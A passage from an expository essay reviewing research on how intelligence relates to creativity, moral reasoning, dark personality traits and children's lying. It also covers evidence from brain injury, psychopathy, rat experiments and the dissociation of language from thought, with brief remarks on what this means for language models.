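| Digit memory | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

Suppose a single factor, g, accounts for all these correlations. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings on g. The square of vocabulary's loading is the product of its correlations with arithmetic and shape patterns, divided by the correlation between those two tests: 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64. Vocabulary's loading is therefore 0.8. The same method gives 0.7 for arithmetic, 0.6 for shape patterns and 0.5 for digit memory. The average of the four squared loadings is about 0.44,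 so g accounts for about 44% of the variation in scores.

We can check the assumption of a single factor by calculating the loading for vocabulary from a different pair of tests. Using shape patterns and digit memory, we get 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30, which is 0.64 again. If different pairs had given very different answers, one factor would not have been enough.

In real scores, tests of similar abilities usually correlate more strongly than a single general factor, g, predicts, so psychologists first group the tests into broader abilities. Two of these are *fluid intelligence*, which is reasoning about unfamiliar problems, and *crystallized intelligence*, which is roughly acquired knowledge. The broader abilities also correlate with one another, and psychologists extract g from those correlations.

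Hardly anyone disputes that g summarizes test scores well, but psychologists disagree about whether it also causes them. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) compares two possibilities. One is that g is like temperature. A factor analysis of readings from several cheap thermometers in different places will find one factor, the temperature, which causes the readings. The other is that g is like an economic index, which summarizes many numbers but doesn't make any company prosper. Factor analysis alone can't show which possibility is closer to the truth.

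### Why the tests correlate

Charles Spearman, who introduced g in 1904, thought it came from a kind of mental energy. Later psychologists have proposed other common causes, including brain speed, brain size and working memory capacity. There is evidence that these matter, but after a century of research none is generally accepted as the single cause.

Edward Thorndike and Godfrey Thomson proposed instead that every test uses many small mental processes, and that any two tests share some of them. If two tests each use ten equally important and unrelated processes, and share five of them, their scores will correlate at 0.5 even though no single process affects every test. Critics replied that some very narrow tests also correlate strongly with g, and that brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and spares the rest. Van der Maas and colleagues aren't sure that all the facts behind these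 criticisms are well established. Kovacs and Conway's newer version of the theory gives a larger role to general processes for controlling thought, which a wide range of tests would require.

In 2006 van der Maas and colleagues offered a third explanation, *mutualism*, in which abilities help one another to grow. A child with a better short-term memory can develop better strategies, for example, and better strategies help her make more of her memory. They adapted an equation that ecologists use for species living together:

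dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ, summed over every other ability j

- xᵢ is the current level of ability i, and dxᵢ/dt is how fast it is growing.
- aᵢ sets the speed of growth.
- Kᵢ is the level the ability would reach without help from the others.
- Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i.

The first part of the equation alone would make an ability grow quickly and then level off at Kᵢ. The second part adds growth that comes from the other abilities. Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, so each ability ends up above Kᵢ by an amount that depends on all the others.

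Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. They drew the limit on each ability (K) independently, with an average of 3, so having a high limit for one ability did not make a high limit for another more likely. When the abilities did not strengthen one another, they were uncorrelated. When each ability strengthened every other by the same small amount (M = 0.05), they correlated at about 0.5 and a single factor fitted them well.

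The condition for growth to stop shows how such weak help can have such a large effect. Someone whose limits are all 3 reaches 12 in every ability. If we raise one of her limits by 1, that ability ends up 1.14 higher, but the other 15 each end up 0.19 higher, which is a larger gain in total (about 2.9). People whose limits are slightly higher on average therefore become better at everything, although one person's higher limit may be in memory and another's in language.

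Van der Maas and colleagues also simulated a common cause by removing the help between abilities and correlating their limits at 0.5. The abilities again correlated at about 0.5. Psychologists therefore need evidence about development to tell the explanations apart, and *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* provides some. The study tested 785 people aged 14 to 25, 566 of them twice, about a year and a half apart on average. Those who began with larger vocabularies improved more at reasoning, and those who began as better reasoners gained more vocabulary. A mutualism model fitted these changes better than a model based on g. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to learn words, so something else, such as a good school, might have caused both improvements.

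Gilles Gignac criticizes mutualism, arguing that g is already stable at age three, when abilities have had little time to strengthen one another. Van der Maas and colleagues dispute his reasoning, and think that a common cause, overlapping processes and abilities strengthening one another may all contribute to g.

The explanations have different implications for a mind that develops in another way. A series of robots might each have one program for language and a separate one for arithmetic. If human abilities correlate because of a common cause such as speed, the robots' abilities should correlate only if something similar, such as the speed of a shared processor, varies from robot to robot. If the cause is overlap, they should correlate only if the two programs share parts that vary. On the mutualist explanation, the correlation depends on whether each robot's progress in language helped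 it learn arithmetic, which could not have happened if an engineer had installed both programs ready-made. A language model learns language and arithmetic together, so it could have links of any of these kinds.

### Intelligence and creativity

Questions on intelligence tests usually have one right answer. Tests of creativity more often measure *divergent thinking*, the ability to think of many different answers. In the Alternate Uses Test, for example, people list as many uses as they can for an ordinary object such as a newspaper. Researchers may count the uses (fluency) or judge how unusual they are (originality).

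Serban, Kepes and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive ability and creativity*, combined 135 samples totaling 65,829 adults. Intelligence and creativity correlated at 0.27, or 0.33 after a correction for measurement error. Most of the original studies hadn't reported how reliable their tests were, so the correction relies largely on average values from other studies. The correlation also varies widely, and Serban and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the corrected correlations lie between 0.09 and 0.57.

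Much of this variation depends on what researchers count as creativity. Intelligence correlated most strongly with creative thinking, especially problem solving, and only weakly with traits such as a creative personality. The correlation also depended on the intelligence test used. It was 0.18 for fluid intelligence, 0.20 for crystallized intelligence and 0.08 for processing speed, but 0.32 for tests that combined several abilities.

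Creative achievement depends less on what a short test can measure, because it also takes time, training and often money. An intelligent person who could write a good novel may never write one. Karwowski, Czerwonka and colleagues (2021), in *How Is Intelligence Test Performance Associated with Creative Achievement?*, found an average correlation of 0.16 between intelligence and creative achievement across 30 studies.

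The popular *threshold hypothesis* holds that intelligence helps creativity only up to an IQ of about 120. About 9% of people score above that on a typical IQ test. *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence* (Weiss, Steger and colleagues, 2020) suggests that the hypothesis began as a misreading of the claim that intelligence is necessary for creativity but not sufficient. Suppose intelligence sets a ceiling on creativity, and people at each level of intelligence are spread evenly between zero and their ceiling. Their average creativity is then half the ceiling. If the ceiling rises steadily with intelligence, creativity will vary more among very intelligent people, but its average will also keep rising, with no threshold at 120 or any other IQ.

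Studies that looked for a threshold have found it at different IQs or not at all. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Relationship between Divergent Thinking and Intelligence*, tested 568 Chinese children aged 11 to 13 and found a threshold at an IQ of about 109 for fluency and 117 for originality. The largest of these studies, *Relationship Between Intelligence and Creative Potential* (Chiang, Siu and colleagues, 2026), covered 9,358 students in Hong Kong aged 6 to 20. Intelligence and fluency correlated at only 0.12, and including a threshold at an IQ of 120 did not improve the predictions.

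The best-fitting single break was at an IQ of about 102. For every ten extra IQ points, students listed about one more use for the object below the break and about 0.3 more above it. This is weak evidence for a threshold, because the model with a break scored only slightly better than a straight line on a standard measure that penalizes complexity. The students also came from an enrichment programme and had an average IQ of about 120. If their scores were roughly normal, only about a tenth of them were below 102. Chiang and colleagues counted uses without scoring originality, so a child who listed many dull uses would have scored higher than one who listed a few brilliant ones.

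Selecting clever participants can also make a correlation look weaker than it is. If intelligence and creativity correlated at 0.5 in the whole population, they would correlate at only about 0.33 among people of above-average intelligence, because their intelligence varies less. Studies of university students or gifted children may therefore underestimate the link in the general population.

### Intelligence and moral reasoning

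The evidence on moral reasoning is much poorer. The review *Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents* found 11 studies of moral development and general intelligence but no meta-analysis, so there is no pooled figure to compare with the one for creativity.

Many researchers measure moral reasoning with the Defining Issues Test, based on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that moral reasoning develops in stages. The second version describes five dilemmas and lists 12 considerations for each, which people rate and rank by importance. People score higher if they favour general moral ideals over personal interests or existing rules. *Intelligence and Moral Development*, a review, cites a finding that students of high academic ability tend to score higher, but that academic ability does not predict scores consistently.

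Someone taking this test has to read about a dilemma and recognize which of several abstract statements matters most, so part of any correlation with intelligence may reflect skill with words. *Regression of Moral Reasoning during Medical Education* notes that education level accounts for 30% to 50% of the variation in scores, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.55 to 0.71. Education may improve people's moral reasoning, but it certainly also teaches them how educated people talk about morality.

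The test has other weaknesses. *To kill or not to kill*, a review of such measures, describes it as reliable but questions whether it can distinguish between mature adults with different moral views, such as those who judge acts by their consequences and those who put duties first. It also suits children poorly because its dilemmas are unlike their everyday conflicts, as *Individual Differences in Moral Development* points out. Because it measures a capacity rather than conduct, a well-read swindler could score highly.

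### Intelligence and the dark traits

Research on whether clever people are less honest has mostly used questionnaires about three traits, known together as the *dark triad*. Narcissism is an inflated view of one's own importance, Machiavellianism is cold and cynical manipulation of other people, and psychopathy is callousness and impulsiveness. All three vary among ordinary people, so a high psychopathy score is not a clinical diagnosis.

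Clearer Thinking, a website that also runs its own psychological studies, reports that two meta-analyses found almost no correlation between intelligence and the dark triad traits. The correlations ranged from −0.05 to 0.03 in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad–Intelligence Connection*, by O'Boyle and colleagues, which combined 48 samples, and from −0.06 to 0.08 in *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* (Michels, 2022), which drew on 143 studies. Even a correlation of 0.08 would account for less than 1% of the variation in a trait. *A Meta-Analytic Review* supported neither the "evil genius" hypothesis, that intelligent people are more manipulative because they are better at it, nor the "compensatory" hypothesis, that less intelligent people manipulate others to make up for their disadvantages.

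Some individual studies found different results. In Clearer Thinking's own sample of 701 people, more intelligent people tended to be less narcissistic (−0.20) and less sadistic (−0.24), though about equally Machiavellian (−0.02). *Grandiose narcissism associates with higher cognitive performance under stress* cites a meta-analysis by Stanek and Ones that found a link between Machiavellianism and fluid intelligence. The averages may also hide differences between groups, since O'Boyle and colleagues found that the results depended somewhat on participants' age and sex and on the intelligence test used.

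A more basic problem is that researchers usually measure these traits by asking people to describe themselves. A skilled manipulator may see no advantage in admitting to manipulation on a questionnaire. If intelligent manipulators hide the trait better than others do, intelligence and manipulativeness could be positively correlated even though the questionnaires show no correlation. The questionnaires also cover much besides dishonesty, such as vanity and recklessness, so their scores can't show how often intelligent people lie.

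Understanding other people's feelings, or *cognitive empathy*, seems more useful to a manipulator than skill at continuing patterns of shapes. Yet *Cold hearts and dark minds*, a meta-analysis, found that people high in Machiavellianism scored slightly lower on it (a correlation of −0.09, from ten studies). The correlation was −0.23 for psychopathy, from 11 studies, and indistinguishable from zero for narcissism. Callous people may understand others less well because they take less notice of them. But some measures of cognitive empathy are based on how often people say they try to see things from someone else's point of view, so a person who is good at this but doesn't care to do it can score low.

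### Children's lies

Children provide a better test of dishonesty, because researchers can watch them lie. The correlation of 0.23 that Lee and Imuta found between lying and theory of mind covers several kinds of behaviour. In one common experiment, a researcher asks a child to guess the identity of a hidden toy, leaves the room and later asks whether the child peeked. A child who falsely denies peeking then has to explain, without giving herself away, how she knew what the toy was. Theory of mind was linked most strongly with keeping up a lie in this way and most weakly with lying spontaneously.

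Another meta-analysis from the same year, *Theory of mind, executive function, and lying in children* (Sai et al., 2021), included 47 papers with 5,099 participants aged 2 to 19. Lying had a correlation of 0.17 with theory of mind and 0.13 with *executive function*, which includes holding things in mind and suppressing impulses such as the urge to blurt out the truth. Executive function was more closely linked with keeping up a lie than with telling one.

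Most of these studies tested children only once. Wang, Gao and Shao (2024), in *Earlier false belief understanding predicts later lie-telling behavior in preschool children*, tested 104 Chinese preschoolers three times, four months apart. The children played the two-cup game from Ding and colleagues' training experiment, with stickers instead of candy. Children who better understood false beliefs lied more at the next test, even after the researchers allowed for age, verbal ability, self-control and family background. Earlier lying did not predict later understanding of false beliefs.

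Zhao and colleagues, however, found no such effect of false beliefs in a similar game. The children they tested were about eight months younger on average, and perhaps too few understood false beliefs for the difference to show. Wang and colleagues also describe a 2019 study in which Victoria Talwar and colleagues tested children at ages four and six and found no link between lying and theory of mind at either age or over time. A link that appears over four months may be hard to detect over two years, because most children learn a great deal about other minds in that time.

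Children with better theory of mind can be more honest in some ways. *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors* cites a study by O'Connor and Evans in which preschoolers with better theory of mind were less likely to cheat at a guessing game. A child who can imagine how the experimenter would feel about cheating may decide against it, and would then have no cheating to lie about.

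### Are capacities more closely linked to each other than to propensities?

The table compares the main results. A creativity test mostly measures what people can do, while a dark-trait questionnaire mostly measures what they tend to do. Creative achievement and children's lies depend on both.

| Traits | Correlation | Evidence | What the second trait is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and divergent thinking | 0.25 | 112 studies, 34,610 people | Capacity |
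| Intelligence and creative achievement | 0.16 | 30 studies | Both |
| Theory of mind and lying in children | 0.17 or 0.23 | 47 papers or 81 studies | Both |
| Intelligence and the dark traits | −0.06 to 0.08 | 143 studies | Propensity |
| Cognitive empathy and psychopathy | −0.23 | 11 studies | Propensity |

The figure for divergent thinking comes from a meta-analysis that Chiang and colleagues describe. In that analysis, the correlation rose to 0.37 in test-like conditions where researchers told people to be creative and scored their originality. Such conditions come close to measuring pure capacity.

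Intelligence correlates more strongly with other capacities than with the dark traits, but not all traits follow this pattern. Cognitive empathy correlates negatively with psychopathy, about as strongly as intelligence correlates positively with divergent thinking. Processing speed and creativity hardly correlate, even though both are closer to capacities than to dark traits.

Comparisons within a single meta-analysis are more informative, because the same researchers chose the studies and combined them in the same way. Serban and colleagues found that intelligence was more closely linked to creative problem solving than to creative personality. Lee and Imuta found that theory of mind was more closely linked to keeping up a lie, which takes skill, than to lying unprompted, which depends more on whether a child is inclined to lie. Both results fit the idea that capacities are more closely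 linked to one another than to propensities.

But researchers usually measure capacities with tests and propensities with questionnaires, and using similar methods tends to make scores correlate. Someone who is tired or bored may do badly on both an intelligence test and a creativity test. Serban and colleagues found their highest correlation for a measure of "cultural intelligence" on which people rated their own knowledge. The same studies also had people rate their own creativity, and the researchers suspect that using self-ratings for both inflated the correlation. To find out how much of the difference between capacities and propensities comes from the methods, researchers would need to observe honest and dishonest behaviour in adults as carefully as they test intelligence.

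Larger samples would give more precise estimates of all these correlations, but they wouldn't show which ones depend on having a human brain and a human childhood.

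## Evidence from brain injury, psychopathy and animal experiments

Brain injuries can sometimes show what happens to one trait when another disappears, because a stroke or a tumour may destroy one ability and leave others intact. Correlations among healthy people can't show this. Researchers can also damage or stimulate a chosen part of an animal's brain and see which traits change.

### Single and double dissociation

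Suppose a man can still name pictures after a stroke but has trouble repeating words. Neuropsychologists call this a *single dissociation* because the injury impaired one ability and spared another. It suggests the two abilities rely on different parts of the brain, but repeating words may just demand more of the same part. Similarly, a weak battery may run a car's radio but fail to start its engine.

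A patient with the opposite pattern makes that explanation much less likely. *Wernicke's functional neuroanatomy model of language turns 150* discusses 30 patients with damage to a bundle of nerve fibres that connects language areas in the left half of the brain. One of them named 95% of pictures correctly but repeated only 60% of words. Another named only 28% of pictures but repeated every word. If repetition were just the harder task, the second patient should have been even worse at repeating than at naming. Such a pair of opposite patterns is called a *double dissociation*. The textbook example, described in *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited*, pairs patients who have trouble producing speech after damage to Broca's area with patients who have trouble understanding it after damage to Wernicke's area.

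Naming and repetition still correlated at 0.73 across the 30 patients, so they were far from statistically separable in this group. Patients who were bad at one task were usually bad at the other, which makes it hard to explain the double dissociation by supposing that naming has an entirely separate route through the brain.

Even with a correlation of 0.73, some patients will be much better at one task than the other. If both sets of scores are roughly normal and measured in standard deviations, the difference between a patient's two scores has a standard deviation of √(2 − 2 × 0.73), or about 0.735. In a group of 30, the largest difference in each direction will typically be about twice that, or 1.5 standard deviations. Some of that difference may be due to chance variation on the day of testing, so a researcher should retest two extreme patients before drawing conclusions from them.

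Even a genuine double dissociation doesn't prove that the brain has a separate system, or *module*, for each ability. A piano with broken strings at one end can't play a bass line, and one with broken strings at the other end can't play a high melody. Yet a piano's strings form a single row, with no boundary between bass and treble.

Double dissociations can also occur in artificial neural networks. *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* (Guest, Caso and Cooper, 2020) discusses the method of training a network on a task, damaging it and seeing what it gets wrong. In 1995 David Plaut damaged a network that had learned to work out the meanings of words from their spelling. Damage in one place mostly impaired abstract words, and damage in another mostly impaired concrete ones, although no part of the network was reserved for either. *Systemic neuropsychology* therefore treats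 a double dissociation as a possible result of changes in how one system controls and recruits its parts.

Defenders of double dissociation now make fairly modest claims for it. The patient JB could hold only a few spoken digits in mind but talked normally. *Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory?* concludes from her case that short-term memory for speech sounds is a separate system, but allows that reasoning about meaning, for example, may be organized differently. We can take a double dissociation as good evidence that damage to an adult brain can remove either of two abilities and leave the other, without assuming anything about how the brain produces them.

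### Patient EVR

In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described an accountant they called EVR. According to Schneider and Koenigs (2017), he had been prudent and responsible at home and at work until surgeons removed a brain tumour when he was 35. The operation damaged both sides of his *ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. Afterwards he put his savings into a business with a disreputable partner and went bankrupt. He also lost several jobs, got divorced twice, and could take hours to choose a restaurant.

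He still scored about 130 on intelligence tests, higher than roughly 98% of people, which was so good that he was suspected of faking his problems. Eslinger and Damasio compared him with patients who had damage higher up or further out in the frontal lobes. Those patients did not change in the same way, so frontal damage in general doesn't explain his changes.

Whether EVR kept his intelligence depends on the definition. He kept whatever IQ tests measure. But by Legg and Hutter's definition, which is about achieving goals, he lost much of it, because he couldn't keep a job or choose a restaurant.

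The patient's deficit is harder to identify. In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Damasio gave him hypothetical social problems, and he was as good as healthy people at thinking of solutions and predicting their consequences. He also reasoned at a high level about Kohlberg's moral dilemmas. But after listing his options in one situation, he said he still wouldn't know what to do. Damasio proposed that the options no longer produced the feelings that normally help people choose.

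Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues devised a card game in 1994 to reproduce the problem. Players draw cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card but carry fines totalling $1,250 in every ten cards, for a net loss of $250. The other two pay $50 a card but carry fines totalling $250 in every ten cards, for a net gain of $250. Healthy players gradually moved to the decks with the smaller payments, while patients with ventromedial damage kept returning to the decks that lost them money.

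Patients with ventromedial damage may play badly mainly because they have trouble abandoning a preference they have already learned, rather than because they don't care about the future. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah found evidence for this explanation in 2005. In the original game, the bad decks pay well for the first few cards, so players learn to like them and then have to change their minds. When Fellows and Farah reordered the cards so that the losses came early, the patients played about as well as healthy people.

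Some philosophers have cited patients like EVR as people who sincerely judge that an act is wrong but have no motivation to avoid it. *Scratching the structure of moral agency* reviews this use and doubts that the data are sufficient to support it. One problem is that the injury changes some of the patients' moral judgements as well as their conduct. In 2007 Michael Koenigs and colleagues found that people with ventromedial damage were unusually willing to approve of acts like pushing a man off a bridge to save five others, though they judged most other dilemmas as healthy people do.

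### Do psychopaths know right from wrong?

Neurologists once called the personality change in such patients "pseudopsychopathy", because it resembles the callousness and irresponsibility of psychopaths. The resemblance doesn't show that psychopaths have the same damage. *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex* (Deming, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) reviewed brain-imaging studies and found mostly no relationship between psychopathy and this part of the brain. Evidence about psychopaths therefore concerns a different group of people, who generally have no known injury and may have been unusual since childhood.

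Clinicians diagnose psychopathy from interviews and criminal records, using a checklist that includes lack of remorse, callousness and impulsiveness. It is therefore partly true by definition that psychopaths care little about others. Researchers have mostly asked whether they also lack moral knowledge.

In a 1995 study, James Blair gave ten psychopathic offenders and ten other offenders the kind of test that Kumar relied on, which asks whether an act would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. The psychopaths distinguished much less between moral rules, such as the one against hitting, and conventions, such as the one against chewing gum in class. Blair inferred that people learn the distinction by responding to other people's distress, and that psychopaths fail to respond this way.

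Blair's psychopaths said that chewing gum and similar acts would be wrong even if someone in authority allowed them. This error was unexpected, because someone who thinks that hitting is merely against the rules should say that it would be fine with permission. Blair suggested that the psychopaths condemned everything because they wanted to seem reformed. Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, notes that the same answers could mean that psychopaths regard every rule as a moral one.

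In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), Eyal Aharoni and colleagues gave 109 offenders a list of acts and asked them to sort out which were wrong regardless of the rules. They told the offenders that exactly half were, so that no one could do well by condemning everything. An offender's total psychopathy score did not predict how accurately he sorted the acts. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

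Levy thinks the new format changed the task, because Blair had asked what the offenders themselves thought, whereas Aharoni and colleagues asked what most people would think, which someone can predict without agreeing. Telling the offenders that half the acts belonged in each group also made the sorting easier. Intelligence accounted for 54% of the variation in their answers, as we might expect if they were working out how other people talk. The emotional part of the psychopathy score was associated with worse performance, but the total score was not.

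In the 2010 study *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser gave 21 moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 men with no criminal record. All three groups were more willing to cause harm in Greene's impersonal dilemmas, like the one with the switch, than in his personal ones, and they did not differ significantly on either kind. During a stressful test, the stress hormone cortisol rose significantly in the other men but not in the psychopaths. The psychopaths' answers therefore seemed normal even though their emotional responses did not.

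This is weak evidence that the groups were alike. With 14 people in one group and 35 in the other, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large. The psychopaths approved of the harmful act more often than the others in 8 of the 11 dilemmas where it would benefit other people, though the difference was not statistically significant.

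Cima and colleagues' wording was also poorly suited to a study of moral knowledge, because "Would you X?" is a question about what someone would do. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports on 102 students who were asked both whether they would act and whether acting was acceptable in the same dilemmas. Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they *would* harm one person to save several, but no more likely to say it was *acceptable*. This fits the claim that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care better than the results of Cima and colleagues, whose study made the claim famous. However, the students were not clinical psychopaths, and their choices were hypothetical.

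*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy correlated 0.16 with unusual answers to dilemmas and 0.10 with less developed moral reasoning on tests based on Kohlberg's theory. The correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the variation in answers. It corresponds to a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations between two equal groups, which is far too small for a study with 14 psychopaths to detect reliably.

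Even that small correlation is difficult to interpret, because Marshall and colleagues counted a willingness to sacrifice one person for several as the unusual answer, and many moral philosophers would give that answer. The meta-analysis did not cover the test that Blair used, but it is still strong evidence against the old idea that psychopaths are blind to morality as some people are blind to colour. Larsen thinks it leaves open the possibility that psychopaths are as disposed to make moral judgements as anyone else.

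Other studies have found more specific differences. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) found that psychopaths were more lenient than other offenders towards people who harmed someone by accident. They suggest that even an accident usually seems bad because people appreciate what the harm feels like to the victim, and that psychopaths don't. *Rational, emotional, or both?*, a study of criminal offenders, found no meaningful link between the total psychopathy score and moral decisions, but found that separate parts of the score were linked to different kinds of decision. If some parts make an answer more likely and others make it less likely, the total may show no link.

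Researchers can separate moral belief from knowledge of other people's morality by asking about both. In a study of American online workers described in *Beyond Trolleyology*, some participants said whether they personally found an act acceptable, and others said whether society would. If psychopathy affected only personal standards, it should not change answers about society. The results suggested that it affects both, so people high in psychopathy may condemn less themselves and also know slightly less about what others condemn.

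Sinnott-Armstrong argues in *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* that psychopaths lack sincere moral beliefs. He co-authored Aharoni's 2012 paper, but has since worked on tests that are harder to fake. In most offenders, words like "murder" automatically prompted a negative response in under a second. This effect was much weaker or absent in offenders high in psychopathy, although they responded as usual to unpleasant words unrelated to morality. Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that psychopaths can state moral rules without appreciating them. But people can hold a belief without reacting quickly to it. An experienced surgeon, for example, may no longer flinch at blood but still believe that bleeding is dangerous.

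The evidence therefore only partly supports the claim that psychopaths "know but don't care". Most psychopaths evidently know which acts other people consider wrong, and they can use this knowledge when it suits them. We don't know whether they also believe that the acts are wrong, since a psychopath who believes it and one who merely knows what to say could give identical answers to most of these tests. Knowing that they understand what others consider wrong is enough for predicting their conduct. The swindler needed to know what his investors would think of fraud, regardless of his own view of it.

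### Wanting and liking

Experiments on rats provide cleaner evidence about desire. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson found a way to measure an animal's enjoyment of food separately from its eagerness to get it, which we would normally take as a sign of enjoyment. A rat that tastes sugar sticks out its tongue rhythmically and may lick its paws, much as a human baby licks its lips. In the procedure described in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, researchers run a sugar solution into the rat's mouth through a tube, film its face from below and count these reactions. The rat doesn't have to approach the food or even decide to swallow it.

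Berridge and Robinson used a poison to destroy the brain cells that supply dopamine in rats. Many scientists had thought that this chemical messenger produced pleasure. Some of the rats lost up to 99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain regions. They stopped seeking food and would have starved in front of it without tube feeding, but they reacted normally when sugar entered their mouths. Berridge and Robinson describe such rats as still liking sugar but no longer wanting it.

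Extra dopamine increases wanting. In 2003 Susana Peciña and colleagues studied mutant mice with about 70% more dopamine than usual between their brain cells. The mice ate more and ran more directly towards a sweet reward, but their faces showed no extra pleasure when they tasted sugar. Robinson and Berridge have proposed that something similar happens in addiction, when people crave a drug more and more without enjoying it any more.

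In these two results, wanting rises or falls while liking stays the same. A double dissociation also requires a change in liking without a change in wanting in the same direction. *The subthalamic nucleus keeps you high on emotion* comes close to showing this. Rats with damage to the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain, showed less pleasure than undamaged rats at every strength of sugar tested (nine animals per group). Earlier experiments had found that such damage makes rats work harder for food.

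Some evidence counts against a clean division between desire and pleasure. When rats drink freely, they lick in bursts, and longer bursts usually mean that they like the drink more. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* reports that drugs that block dopamine shorten these bursts, just as diluting a sugary drink does. This suggests that dopamine affects pleasure as well as desire. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* replies that licking can't measure pleasure alone, because a rat has to want a drink to keep licking.

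Dopamine activity also tracks how good a taste is. In *Dopamine activity encodes the changing valence of the same stimulus*, rats whose dopamine cells responded more to sugar in the mouth tended to prefer sugar when they could choose. This is consistent with the experiments on dopamine-depleted rats, because dopamine activity can track how good a taste is without producing the pleasure.

Motivation and pleasure, two of the three aspects of desire that Schroeder distinguished, therefore look causally separable in rodents, at least for food. The experiments provide real examples of animals that pursue food without enjoying it more, or enjoy food they won't pursue.

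### Language and thought

Careful tests often show that people who lose language can still think. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues studied three men with severe *aphasia*, a loss of language after brain damage. The men couldn't reliably use grammar to work out who did what to whom, so they confused "the girl pushed the boy" with "the boy pushed the girl". Yet they could tell 5 − 10 from 10 − 5 and solve problems with brackets, where the order of the symbols matters just as much. Varley and Michael Siegal had earlier found that a man with severe grammatical difficulties could still work out what somebody with a false belief would do.

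Brain scans of healthy people support the same conclusion. Evelina Fedorenko and others have found that brain areas that respond to sentences respond little or not at all when people do arithmetic or solve logic puzzles. In *semantic dementia*, which is roughly the reverse of aphasia, patients may speak fluently and grammatically while losing their knowledge of what words mean and what objects are.

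Kyle Mahowald, Fedorenko and colleagues applied these findings to AI in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, which first appeared in 2023. They distinguished *formal* linguistic competence (knowing the rules and patterns of a language) from *functional* competence (using language to do things in the world). Choosing "are" over "is" in "the keys to the cabinet are here" takes formal competence. Working out that whoever has the keys can open the cabinet takes functional competence, which draws on reasoning, general knowledge and an understanding of other people. They warned against inferring that a system good at language must be good at thought, or that one bad at thought must be bad at language.

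They judged that language models had developed very strong formal competence but that their functional competence was still unreliable. That was fair for the models they examined, but it soon went out of date. In July 2025, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. Models have improved further since then.

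This progress is consistent with the distinction and in one respect supports it. Mahowald and colleagues thought that functional competence would often require more than learning to predict text, and developers achieved much of the improvement in reasoning by rewarding models for correct answers after pre-training. The models' grammar hardly changed, but it had so little room to improve that this isn't strong evidence of independence. The human dissociation was a poor basis for predicting that models would remain weak at reasoning, because one network may or may not be able to learn both language and logic even though people process them in different brain areas.

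Researchers have since looked for a similar division inside language models. Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues used a method from brain scanning to find the units in 18 models that responded most selectively to language. Switching off those units severely damaged the models' language, while switching off randomly chosen units did not. Only some of the models had comparable units for reasoning or understanding other people. To reproduce the evidence from aphasia, a model would also have to keep reasoning after losing its language. This is hard to test because a language model reads every problem and writes every answer in words.

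### From finished brains to growing ones

All the aphasic men had learned arithmetic before they lost their language, presumably from teachers who talked to them. Their cases show that someone can do arithmetic without much grammar, but leave open whether someone could learn it that way.

Language may help people learn to understand false beliefs, even if they no longer need it for this once they have learned. The man whom Varley and Siegal tested still understood false beliefs after losing most of his grammar. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas studied deaf adults in Nicaragua who had grown up with an early form of a new sign language that had few signs for thinking and knowing. These adults did poorly on false-belief tasks, but they did better two years later, after they had picked up more of these signs.

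Moral concern may depend on feeling in the same way. People who suffer ventromedial damage as adults generally still say that it is wrong to hurt others or break rules for their own benefit. In 2014 Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues found that people who suffered such damage while growing up were more willing to approve of these acts. In two earlier cases, patients injured before they were 16 months old grew up with normal intelligence but little guilt or empathy, and as adults they reasoned about moral dilemmas mainly in terms of avoiding punishment. EVR kept his moral knowledge after losing part of his frontal lobes, but he might never have acquired it if the damage had occurred when he was a baby. Cases of early damage are rare, and an early injury can disrupt a childhood in many ways, so we can't be sure that missing emotions caused these patients' moral problems.

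Adults' strengths and weaknesses can even be the reverse of those they had as infants. Adults with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, tend to be much better with words than with numbers, which some psychologists took as evidence of an inborn language module. In 1999, Sarah Paterson, Annette Karmiloff-Smith and colleagues tested toddlers with the syndrome. These toddlers were as far behind in vocabulary as toddlers with Down's syndrome, who grow up to have weaker language, but were better at telling small numbers of objects apart. A strong adult ability may therefore have started out weak and developed by an unusual route.

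Even studies of children show only how people usually acquire a trait. Levy points out that empathy might be the normal way to learn moral concepts but not the only way, since a psychopath can learn which acts other people condemn from how they talk. Language models, which learn from vast amounts of such talk, might acquire moral knowledge the same way, without the feelings that a child seems to need.

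## How the traits vary from one AI model to another

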